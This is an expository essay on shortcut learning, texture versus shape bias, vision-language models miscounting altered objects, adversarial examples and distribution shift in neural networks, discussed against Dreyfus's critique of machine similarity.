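A network can do well on every test its developers give it and still depend on a cue they would consider irrelevant. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situations people care about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that work on the training data and on held-back data from the same source, but fail on data that differ systematically from both. They grouped many known failures under this term and listed the tank legend among its forerunners.

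In a small demonstration, researchers trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, all the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and all the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the figures could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

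Position, shape and size all fit the training pictures, since the moons were also smaller than the stars. Held-back pictures from the same source cannot distinguish between these rules, just as more red squares and blue circles could not separate shape from colour. They also don't reveal that a network is using a slightly less reliable cue. If a cue agrees with the correct label in 99 per cent of cases from one source, a network that uses only that cue will score about 99 per cent on held-back cases from the same source, and testing it on ten times as many will only make the estimate of that score more precise. Somebody has to find cases in which the cue gives the wrong label, whether on purpose or by luck.

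Geirhos and colleagues call the result "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". This is very close to the Dreyfus brothers' remark that a network that gives an unexpected answer may have been using a different definition of the type all along.

### Backgrounds, hospitals and shared words

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each trap's pictures share the same background, so they can help test whether a network recognizes an animal or the place where it usually appears. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 traps in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on pictures from ten of the traps, all taken on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites, and on pictures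 from nine other sites with the same kinds of animal in broadly similar proportions.

The network misclassified 19 per cent of the animals at familiar sites and 41 per cent at new ones. Tests at familiar sites alone would have given the researchers no reason to expect the higher figure. The background does not fully explain the difference, however. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 per cent, so the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The cameras also differed in lighting and viewing angle, and a crop usually contains some scenery around the animal. Beery and colleagues illustrated the reliance on background more directly by giving three photographs to a commercial labelling service. It recognized a cow in an alpine pasture, but for cows on a beach its top labels included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

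Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case, reported by John Zech and others, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others.

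Suppose a network trains on 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals, and 400 patients at the first have pneumonia but only 20 at the second. If it answers "pneumonia" for every scan from the first hospital and no scan from the second, it will find 400 of the 420 cases and correctly clear 980 of the 1,580 other patients, without using any information about their lungs. This rule is useless at a third hospital. A doctor may also consider how common a disease is among the hospital's patients, so the cue has some relevance, unlike a star's position, but the doctor would not make a diagnosis from it alone.

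Language models have shortcuts too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the test that later separated the 100 BERT networks. They suspected that language models not only count shared words when they judge whether one sentence implies another, but also follow two narrower rules of thumb:

- A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. But "the nurse beside the pilot slept" contains "the pilot slept" and does not imply it.
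- It implies any complete grammatical part of itself. But "if the pilot slept, the nurse worked" does not imply that the pilot slept.

HANS contains many pairs for which all these rules fail, and BERT and the other models the researchers tested did very poorly on it.

BERT also did well on a test of finding the correct line of reasoning in everyday arguments. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it relied on superficial cues such as the word "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed them. HANS gives stronger evidence about which rule a network is using, because a network that follows the wrong rule will consistently give the wrong answer, while one that has only lost a helpful cue would guess.

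### Texture or shape?

In the best-known experiment on shortcuts in vision, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly called such a picture a cat, while the networks mostly called it an elephant. The researchers concluded that the networks were biased towards texture.

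They measured this with a ratio:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that classifies 30 pictures by shape and 70 by texture has a shape bias of 30 per cent. Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture do not count.

The result seemed a clear case of a network picking up the wrong similarity, but later work made texture bias look less like a fixed property of networks. A study by Hermann and others found that training objectives and data augmentation affected the bias more than architecture did. The bias was also weaker in vision transformers, a newer type of network in which distant parts of a picture can influence each other in every layer, and in networks that learn from pictures and language together. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on small pictures with conflicting cues. Standard networks still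 relied mainly on texture, while networks with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainting program also copied colour and bits of outline from the texture picture, so a network that answered "elephant" was not necessarily relying on texture. The program also covered the background with texture, so the texture took up more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

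In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into 9 square tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling 36 smaller tiles also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a handle. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserved edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 category names. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

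| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network. The accuracy of the version with basic training collapsed when the image tiles were shuffled. Each tile keeps its texture, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network had relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depended on local shape.

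The 2019 test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while the newer one shows which cue it needs. A network could follow texture whenever the two conflict and still recognize most elephants with their texture smoothed away. Removing one cue can also make a network seem not to rely on it when the network has switched to another. Burgert and colleagues partly dealt with this by removing two kinds of information at once, and networks still did best when only shape was left.

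Their method has weaknesses. Shuffling the tiles creates artificial edges between them, which may cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to the lost shape. Some modern training methods distort pictures in similar ways, so certain networks may have been trained on images like these. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with great confidence, so the unaltered pictures were probably easier for networks than a random selection would have been.

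Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that the result depends on how the test is scored. A network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent, though the first can hardly use either cue. The test also allows only a few categories as answers, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" gets credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not on the list.

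The list of categories that a network can choose from makes a large difference to its measured shape bias. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the 2019 pictures on average and the texture in 21 per cent. With the short list, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. These averages give a shape bias of 4/25 = 16 per cent on the full list and 20/50 = 40 per cent on the short one, for the same networks and pictures. People also had trouble with the pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, participants' answers scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. It is hard to say that a network prefers the wrong cue when people cannot agree on what one of the cues is.

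It is therefore too simple to say that networks see texture and people see shape, but older networks did differ from people. With images shuffled in 36 tiles, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28 per cent, a difference that anyone who rejects the texture account still has to explain. Better training closed much of this gap without a change of architecture, and CLIP came within a percentage point of people. Some other networks did no better than the basic ResNet-50, including MobileNetV3, which kept 22 per cent.

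The cues that networks relied on also depended on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and satellite images, and found that the medical networks depended more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. This is reasonable, since colour is often important in diagnosing skin disease, and fields and housing estates look like patterns from above. Forcing every network to rely on shape would make some of them perform worse.

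### Current models and five-legged dogs

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have trained on far more varied data than the networks of 2019, but they still make a related kind of mistake. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five leading models to count. The models were right every time about the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17 per cent across all subjects and 2 per cent on animals' legs. Three quarters of their answers matched the familiar number or pattern instead of what the picture showed. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later, did similarly badly.

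Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of the models' vision components, and it got the number of legs right 95 per cent of the time. The information about the extra leg was therefore in the representation, but the models did not use it in their answers. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, the models' accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the familiar setting helped trigger the familiar answer.

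*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with a less extreme result. It gave 16 models 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, and in 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures the models gave the usual number. They overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6 per cent. People scored 98.9 per cent on normal pictures and 97.5 per cent on altered ones, although each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which is likely to be more accurate than one person's answer.

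Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to get the models to look more carefully. Calling a parrot just "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the model must have recognized the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and warning the models that some pictures were altered raised it by the same amount. Most of the tests ran without the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points. The researchers did not try this with the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, so these may do better in normal use.

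Newer models have improved unevenly. A results table on ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page lists scores on the test by Vo and colleagues of 77.4 per cent for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 62 for its predecessor Seed1.8, 50.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 28 for GPT-5.2 and 21.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. On an ordinary counting test in the same table, all five score between 90 and 98 per cent. These are a developer's figures for its own and competing models, but they show that a model can count well and still give the familiar answer when the picture contradicts it. The problem extends beyond counting, though *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that counting suffered most among the kinds of altered picture it covered.

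This failure differs from the one in the tank story, where the network grouped pictures by sunshine, which nobody wanted. A model that treats a five-legged dog as a dog is grouping it as people would. The dog is like other dogs for most purposes, and someone asked what animal it is should ignore the extra leg. The similarity misleads only when the question is how many legs this dog has. People then look at the legs, but the models often do not. Dreyfus had argued that much of intelligence lies in changing the standard of similarity to suit the context. These results support that claim better than the tank story would, even if it were true.

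### Does the blame lie with the network?

Some of these networks arguably generalized correctly from their training data. Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons indicated that shape was the right cue, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". On this view, the trainer made the mistake by collecting pictures in which position also gave the answer.

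Dreyfus could accept this, since his argument starts from it. He would add that people who saw the same pictures would typically go by shape. The dataset is also not the only cause, because a convolutional network could not have used position in this way. Trained on the same pictures, it would have learned a different rule, though not necessarily one based on shape. It is harder to blame the data for the five-legged dogs, because models that count ordinary objects with 90 per cent accuracy had training that taught them to count.

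People and animals use shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of the walls. Rats have poor colour vision, however, and these were using the smell of the paint. Dreyfus could cite this example, because it shows a creature with senses different from ours picking up different similarities.

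Students are a harder case for Dreyfus. A student who memorizes a chapter for a multiple-choice exam has a human body and human needs, and his need for a good grade is what leads him to take the shortcut. So a learner who shares our needs may still not extend a lesson as the teacher intended. Still, the student probably knows that he hasn't understood the chapter and would study differently for an essay question. Surroundings also influence people, who recognize objects faster where they expect them, but a missing or unusual background harms their accuracy much less than it harmed that of the networks in 2020. The reply shows that people take shortcuts too, but not that they take the same ones as machines, which is what Dreyfus denied.

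The most serious challenge to Dreyfus comes from broader training data. If enough training pictures show cows on beaches, grass stops being a reliable cue for cows. Geirhos and colleagues thought in 2020 that collecting more data rarely got rid of shortcuts, because large datasets contain systematic patterns too, but that changing the data to break a particular pattern could work. Dreyfus could easily accept the second method, because a person still supplies the intelligence by noticing the misleading cue and deciding which pictures to add.

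CLIP is harder for Dreyfus to explain. It has no body, and it learned from captioned pictures without anyone telling it which cues to ignore, yet shuffling image tiles and removing colour affected it about as much as they affected people. This is evidence against his claim that the odds are overwhelmingly against a network without a body generalizing as people do. The evidence is limited because two observers can lose the same amount of accuracy but make mistakes on different pictures. Earlier studies cited by Burgert and colleagues found that even robust networks made different errors from people.

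More data of the same kind may not help with altered objects, because every additional photograph of a normal dog makes "four" a safer answer to how many legs a dog has. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in two families that Vo and colleagues tested, but better in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested. The higher scores of the Seed models suggest that training can remove much of the problem. Dreyfus could again credit the people who chose the pictures if ByteDance achieved those scores by adding altered pictures to the training data, but not if the scores came from a general improvement in how the models use what is in a picture.

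## What do adversarial examples show?

Anyone could see the fifth leg in the altered pictures of dogs, but networks can also change their answers because of alterations that people do not notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called such pictures adversarial examples. The term covers any input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network changes its answer but people would not change theirs.

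The researchers took a picture that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and had a program search for the smallest change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although each looked unchanged.

The networks tolerated random noise much better than deliberate changes. One network still classified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them almost unreadable to people. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also fooled other networks. When digits were altered to fool one small network, another with fewer hidden units misclassified 20 per cent of them, but it made no errors on digits with a larger amount of random noise.

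Adversarial examples are exceptions to Dreyfus's claim that similar inputs will produce the same or similar output, which most researchers had assumed was true at least for nearly identical pictures. People cannot tell the original picture from the altered one, and the numbers that encode them hardly differ, yet the network puts them in different categories. Random changes very rarely have this effect, so a network can have this weakness and still do well on ordinary photographs.

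### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.1. Someone raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change pushes the score up by 0.001 on average, and together they raise it by

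0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0

although no single input has visibly changed. If the classifier answers "yes" to positive scores, a picture that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and gets the opposite answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have a size of 0.1, random changes typically move the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A colour photograph can easily have 100,000 inputs, so even smaller changes may be enough.

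Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like this sum because their designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. Backpropagation can calculate whether brightening each pixel of a picture would raise or lower the network's error. A program can then brighten or darken every pixel by the same small amount, choosing whichever change raises the error. This procedure raised a simple linear classifier's error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent when it had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The changes to the digits were visible, but people could still read them easily.

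Others had used the distance between two pictures in a network's representation to measure how different the pictures look to people. The researchers also concluded that this measure cannot be right in general if two pictures that look identical end up in different classes.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the explanation's main assumption, that a network is linear in the region around a picture. The original and altered pictures lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the harmful direction than in a random one. This refutes the exact form of the explanation. Many small changes could still add up across several regions, and the success of the one-step procedure suggests that they often do.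 But the adding up of small changes does not explain why training would give weight to patterns that people cannot see.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks use these patterns because they help to classify ordinary pictures. They tested this idea with a surprising experiment:

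1. Train a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. Assign each category a wrong one. For example, every deer gets the target "dog", and every dog the target "frog".
3. Alter each training picture slightly until the network gives the target label. People still see a deer.
4. Relabel the picture with its target. To people, the entire collection now looks mislabelled.
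5. Train a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing would give 10 per cent. If it had learned what people see in the training pictures, it would have called a real deer a dog and a real dog a frog. In another version, the researchers chose each picture's target at random. They repeated both versions with a reduced form of ImageNet.

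| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 (%) | Correct on reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the fixed version, every training picture labelled "dog" showed some other animal or object. If the new network recognized a real dog, it must have learned "dog" from the faint alterations, and pictures of real dogs must contain something like them. The result therefore suggests that networks use real regularities that people cannot see.

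Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change someone could make to the input. Suppose one measurement averages 1 for dogs and −1 for frogs, and another averages 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for frogs. If such a change can shift either average by 0.05, it can reverse the sign of the second but not the first, so the second measurement is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both, and thousands of measurements like the second may together predict the label very well.

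In their view, a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". They describe the problem as a human one, since people chose the standard by which the two pictures count as the same. Much of this matches Dreyfus's objection. Their view would also explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks, because different networks find the same faint patterns in the same kind of data. The similarity found in the comparisons of networks' representations may then come partly from patterns that people cannot perceive.

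### Disputes about the experiment

The alterations may have contained faint traces of features that people do see, which would weaken this evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier using only features that he could show to be robust. When trained on the collection with random targets, the classifier got 23.5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, so visible features explain at least part of the original random-target result. With fixed targets it got only 6.8 per cent, which is below chance. The fixed-target result is therefore the stronger evidence, even though accuracy in the original experiment was lower with fixed targets.

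The computer scientist Eric Wallace objected that the second network was only recovering what the first had learned from correctly labelled pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that information passes from one network to the other in this way, but replied that it can only pass through the alterations. If the alterations contained nothing useful, they argued, the second network would do badly on ordinary pictures. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a network trained differently would ever have found these patterns.

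Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He altered pictures so that one network mislabelled them while ten others still labelled them correctly. These pictures fooled the first network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1 per cent of the time. He then repeated the wrong-label experiment with his pictures, giving each class the label of another. A network trained on them got 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs right and gave the shifted label 75.9 per cent of the time, as one would expect if it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

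The patterns were also useful mainly for one kind of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built collections of pictures with mostly robust or mostly non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways. In supervised training, the non-robust collection gave about 65 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave. They also trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures without labels, and then trained a simple classifier on its representations. With this method, the non-robust collection gave only 14 per cent of the ordinary accuracy, while the robust collection gave 86 per cent. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to shortcuts that work only for the training method that produced them. However, they extracted the features from networks with supervised training, which may have put the other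 methods at a disadvantage.

Some of the patterns may also be more familiar than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The alterations for a single network look like noise, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the alterations from many networks could reveal a frog shape. Each network's alterations may therefore contain a faint version of something familiar.

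### Patterns, noise and artefacts

Buckner argued in 2020 that some of the invisible patterns may be artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Much of this debate assumed that the patterns must be either real regularities or random noise, but an artefact is neither. Lens flare, for example, is not part of the scene, yet the same light and the same lens will produce it again.

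An artefact can contain useful information. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to estimate the train's speed. Buckner's closest comparison to networks comes from signal processing. Engineers can add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another, but the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong level for the signal there.

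Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that people miss some real patterns. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and can see differences that most people cannot. He speculates that networks trained to predict how proteins fold may succeed by tracking patterns too complex for people to grasp. Evolution did not prepare people to notice such features. But Quine expected science to outgrow the inborn sense of similarity, and Buckner thinks he would probably have accepted these features if they led to better predictions.

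The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not settle which of these possibilities is right, since artefacts can also predict labels on new photographs. Artefacts could also explain why one adversarial example fools several networks, because networks of similar design could distort pictures in similar ways, just as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flare. The finding by Li and colleagues fits the artefact account fairly well, because an artefact of supervised training should become less useful when the training changes. Buckner advises finding out where each kind of pattern comes from before trusting or discarding it. The source matters for Dreyfus's objection because a network that uses real patterns invisible to people has a different standard of similarity but may capture more information about the world, while one that relies on artefacts it cannot correct for will sometimes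 make mistakes.

### Do people share any of these sensitivities?

People might respond to some of the same alterations without knowing it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Gamaleldin Elsayed and others, mentions several clues, including a picture of a cat that researchers had altered so that a network would classify it as a computer even after rotations and similar changes. The alterations gave the picture features that looked like parts of a computer. Elsayed and his colleagues then made altered pictures that could fool people who had only a limited time to look. This suggests that people's first impressions are more like a network's responses than their judgments after a longer look are.

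*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle alterations also influence people. But that influence can be much weaker than a changed classification. A network may confidently call an altered elephant a clock, while a person may take the alteration for a harmless flaw in the image.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine would give an adversarial image. They report that people reliably agreed with the machine across many types of image, including photographs, handwritten digits and patterns resembling television static. They suggest that networks may model human perception quite well but never learned the difference between what something looks like and what it is. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without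 believing it is one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. The agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images, and people seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement also depended on which answers people could choose from. If the other options for a yellow and black striped pattern are all blue or green things, a person could pick the machine's answer, "school bus", without seeing a bus. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Guessing the machine's answer is also easier than perceiving the image the same way, so these experiments are weaker evidence of a shared sense of similarity than the ones in which the alterations affected people's own perception.

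The comparison between people and networks is not quite fair, because a program can calculate the most harmful alteration for a network but not for a person. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that each person's visual system might have its own adversarial examples, which would be very hard to find without access to that system's connections. So adversarial examples show that a network's similarities differ from ours, but they don't show that human vision lacks comparable weaknesses.

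### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Conversely, a network can treat two pictures as the same when people see no resemblance between them. In the pooling example, 1100 and 0011 became indistinguishable in this way. With a large network, a program can start from random noise and adjust it until the hidden units respond almost as they do to a particular photograph. Li and colleagues did this for networks with ordinary training, and the resulting pictures still looked like noise to people.

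Jenelle Feather and others studied model metamers, which are inputs, such as pictures, that a network treats as equivalent to a natural input but that people often cannot recognize. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look the same to a person. According to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Feather's group found that how well people recognized one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks did. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect.

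This partly supports the Dreyfus brothers' suspicion that networks can agree on ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones. But it does not fit a simple division between human and machine similarity, because the other networks classified these pictures the same way people did.

### Does training for robustness make networks more human-like?

The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, a program looks for the small change that causes the largest error, and the network then trains on the changed picture with the correct label. In symbols, the aim is to minimize the average over the training pictures of

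max error(x + δ, y),

where x is the picture, y its label, and δ ranges over all the changes below a chosen size. The designer is thereby telling the network that pictures within that distance of each other count as the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, and the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

Robustness is much harder to achieve on large photographs. Reznik and colleagues examined four of the strongest robust networks available for ImageNet. The best, Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7 per cent of unaltered pictures, but only 62.3 per cent when a standard set of attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. A tiny change could therefore still make it misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it had recognized. For a robust ResNet-101, accuracy fell from 71.0 to 42.2 per cent. These figures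 cover only changes of this type and size, and a network that resists them may still be vulnerable to others.

There is good evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people in some respects. When Li and colleagues adjusted random noise again, this time using robust networks, the resulting pictures contained recognizable shapes and colours. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which Golan and others created pictures that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently. People's answers tended to match the robust network's. But when two robust networks classified the pictures differently, people often could not recognize anything in them.

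Reznik and colleagues therefore designed a test with more recognizable pictures. They took two robust networks and used an image generator to search for pictures that one network would confidently label a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each network's labels matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent). A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time.

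The 50 per cent figure counts against the networks less than it seems to, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one agrees with the person, and the pair must average 50 per cent. One network could still have matched people on most pictures while its rivals did not, but none did. A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so these networks captured much, though clearly not all, of people's sense of the categories. The researchers found no sign that the more robust networks among the 17 agreed with people more.

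This is roughly what we would expect from the designer's dilemma. Adversarial training imposes one human judgment, that tiny changes do not matter, but gives no direct guidance about pictures farther from the training examples.

Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what pictures of each category look like, instead of only to tell the categories apart. They cite a 2024 study by Jaini and others in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators came close to human accuracy on unusual pictures and made errors much like people's. No one has yet tested whether such classifiers would also draw the boundaries between ImageNet categories where people do.

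## What happens when new cases differ from the training data?

Most unfamiliar cases come from ordinary changes rather than from an attacker. Someone moves a camera, or a hospital buys a new scanner, and the network receives images unlike the ones it trained on. The term "distribution shift" covers all such changes, but some are much harder to deal with than others.

### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Example |
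|---|---|
| The surroundings | A network trained on cows in pastures receives a picture of a cow on a beach |
| The image quality | The picture is blurred, or it is a drawing instead of a photograph |
| The mix of cases | Half the patients in the training data had a disease that is rare at a new hospital |
| The relation between cue and answer | Figures that used to be a reason to buy fuel become a reason to save it |

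New surroundings and new image quality change the pictures but not the right answers, so a cow photographed on a beach should still be labeled a cow. Researchers call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same.

A network's alarms can become less reliable when the mix of cases changes, even if each kind of case looks the same as before. Suppose a network raises an alarm for 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and 10 per cent of those who don't. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 50 have it, the network raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so most of its alarms are wrong.

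When the relation between input and answer, P(Y | X), changes, the same input calls for a different answer. Only this kind of shift matches Dreyfus's oil-shock example, because the same figures on stocks and demand called for different advice after 1973. A shortcut failure is usually a milder problem, because the full input still determines the right answer even when the cue the network relied on no longer predicts it.

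The best-known image tests change only the surroundings or the look of the pictures, and people mostly still know the right answers. These tests are relevant to Dreyfus's main objection, about which similarities a network follows, but not to his separate claim that a network cannot detect when its training has gone out of date.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test to collect 10,000 new test pictures. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. Networks trained on ImageNet still scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet from 56.5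 to 44.0.

Such a drop can have three sources:

drop = adaptation to the old test + difference between the two sets of pictures + chance

With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way. The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. These results count against adaptation as the cause of the loss. Researchers had been adjusting their networks for years to do well on the same test pictures, so if adaptation were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most. The Dreyfus brothers had been suspicious of success stories because of much the same kind of adjustment.

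Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had gathered, the networks' scores almost matched the original ones. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people can do equally well on both sets. A change that matters little to people therefore lowered the networks' scores by an amount that Recht and colleagues estimated as five years of progress.

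Other tests from this period changed the pictures more. ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and others published in 2019, shows everyday objects rotated at random, against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints, so a model can't rely on an object's usual setting to identify it. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of things in ImageNet's categories. WILDS (2021), by Pang Wei Koh and others, including Beery from the camera-trap study, collects datasets with shifts that arise in practice.

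### Accuracy on the line

In the results of Recht and colleagues, one can predict a network's score on the new pictures quite accurately from its score on the old ones:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both accuracies are in per cent. John Miller and others studied such correlations in 2021 and called the pattern "accuracy on the line". It makes it harder to show that a network has become more robust, because any improvement on ordinary pictures also tends to raise accuracy on shifted ones.

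In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and others dealt with this by measuring how far a network lies above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts from the original test

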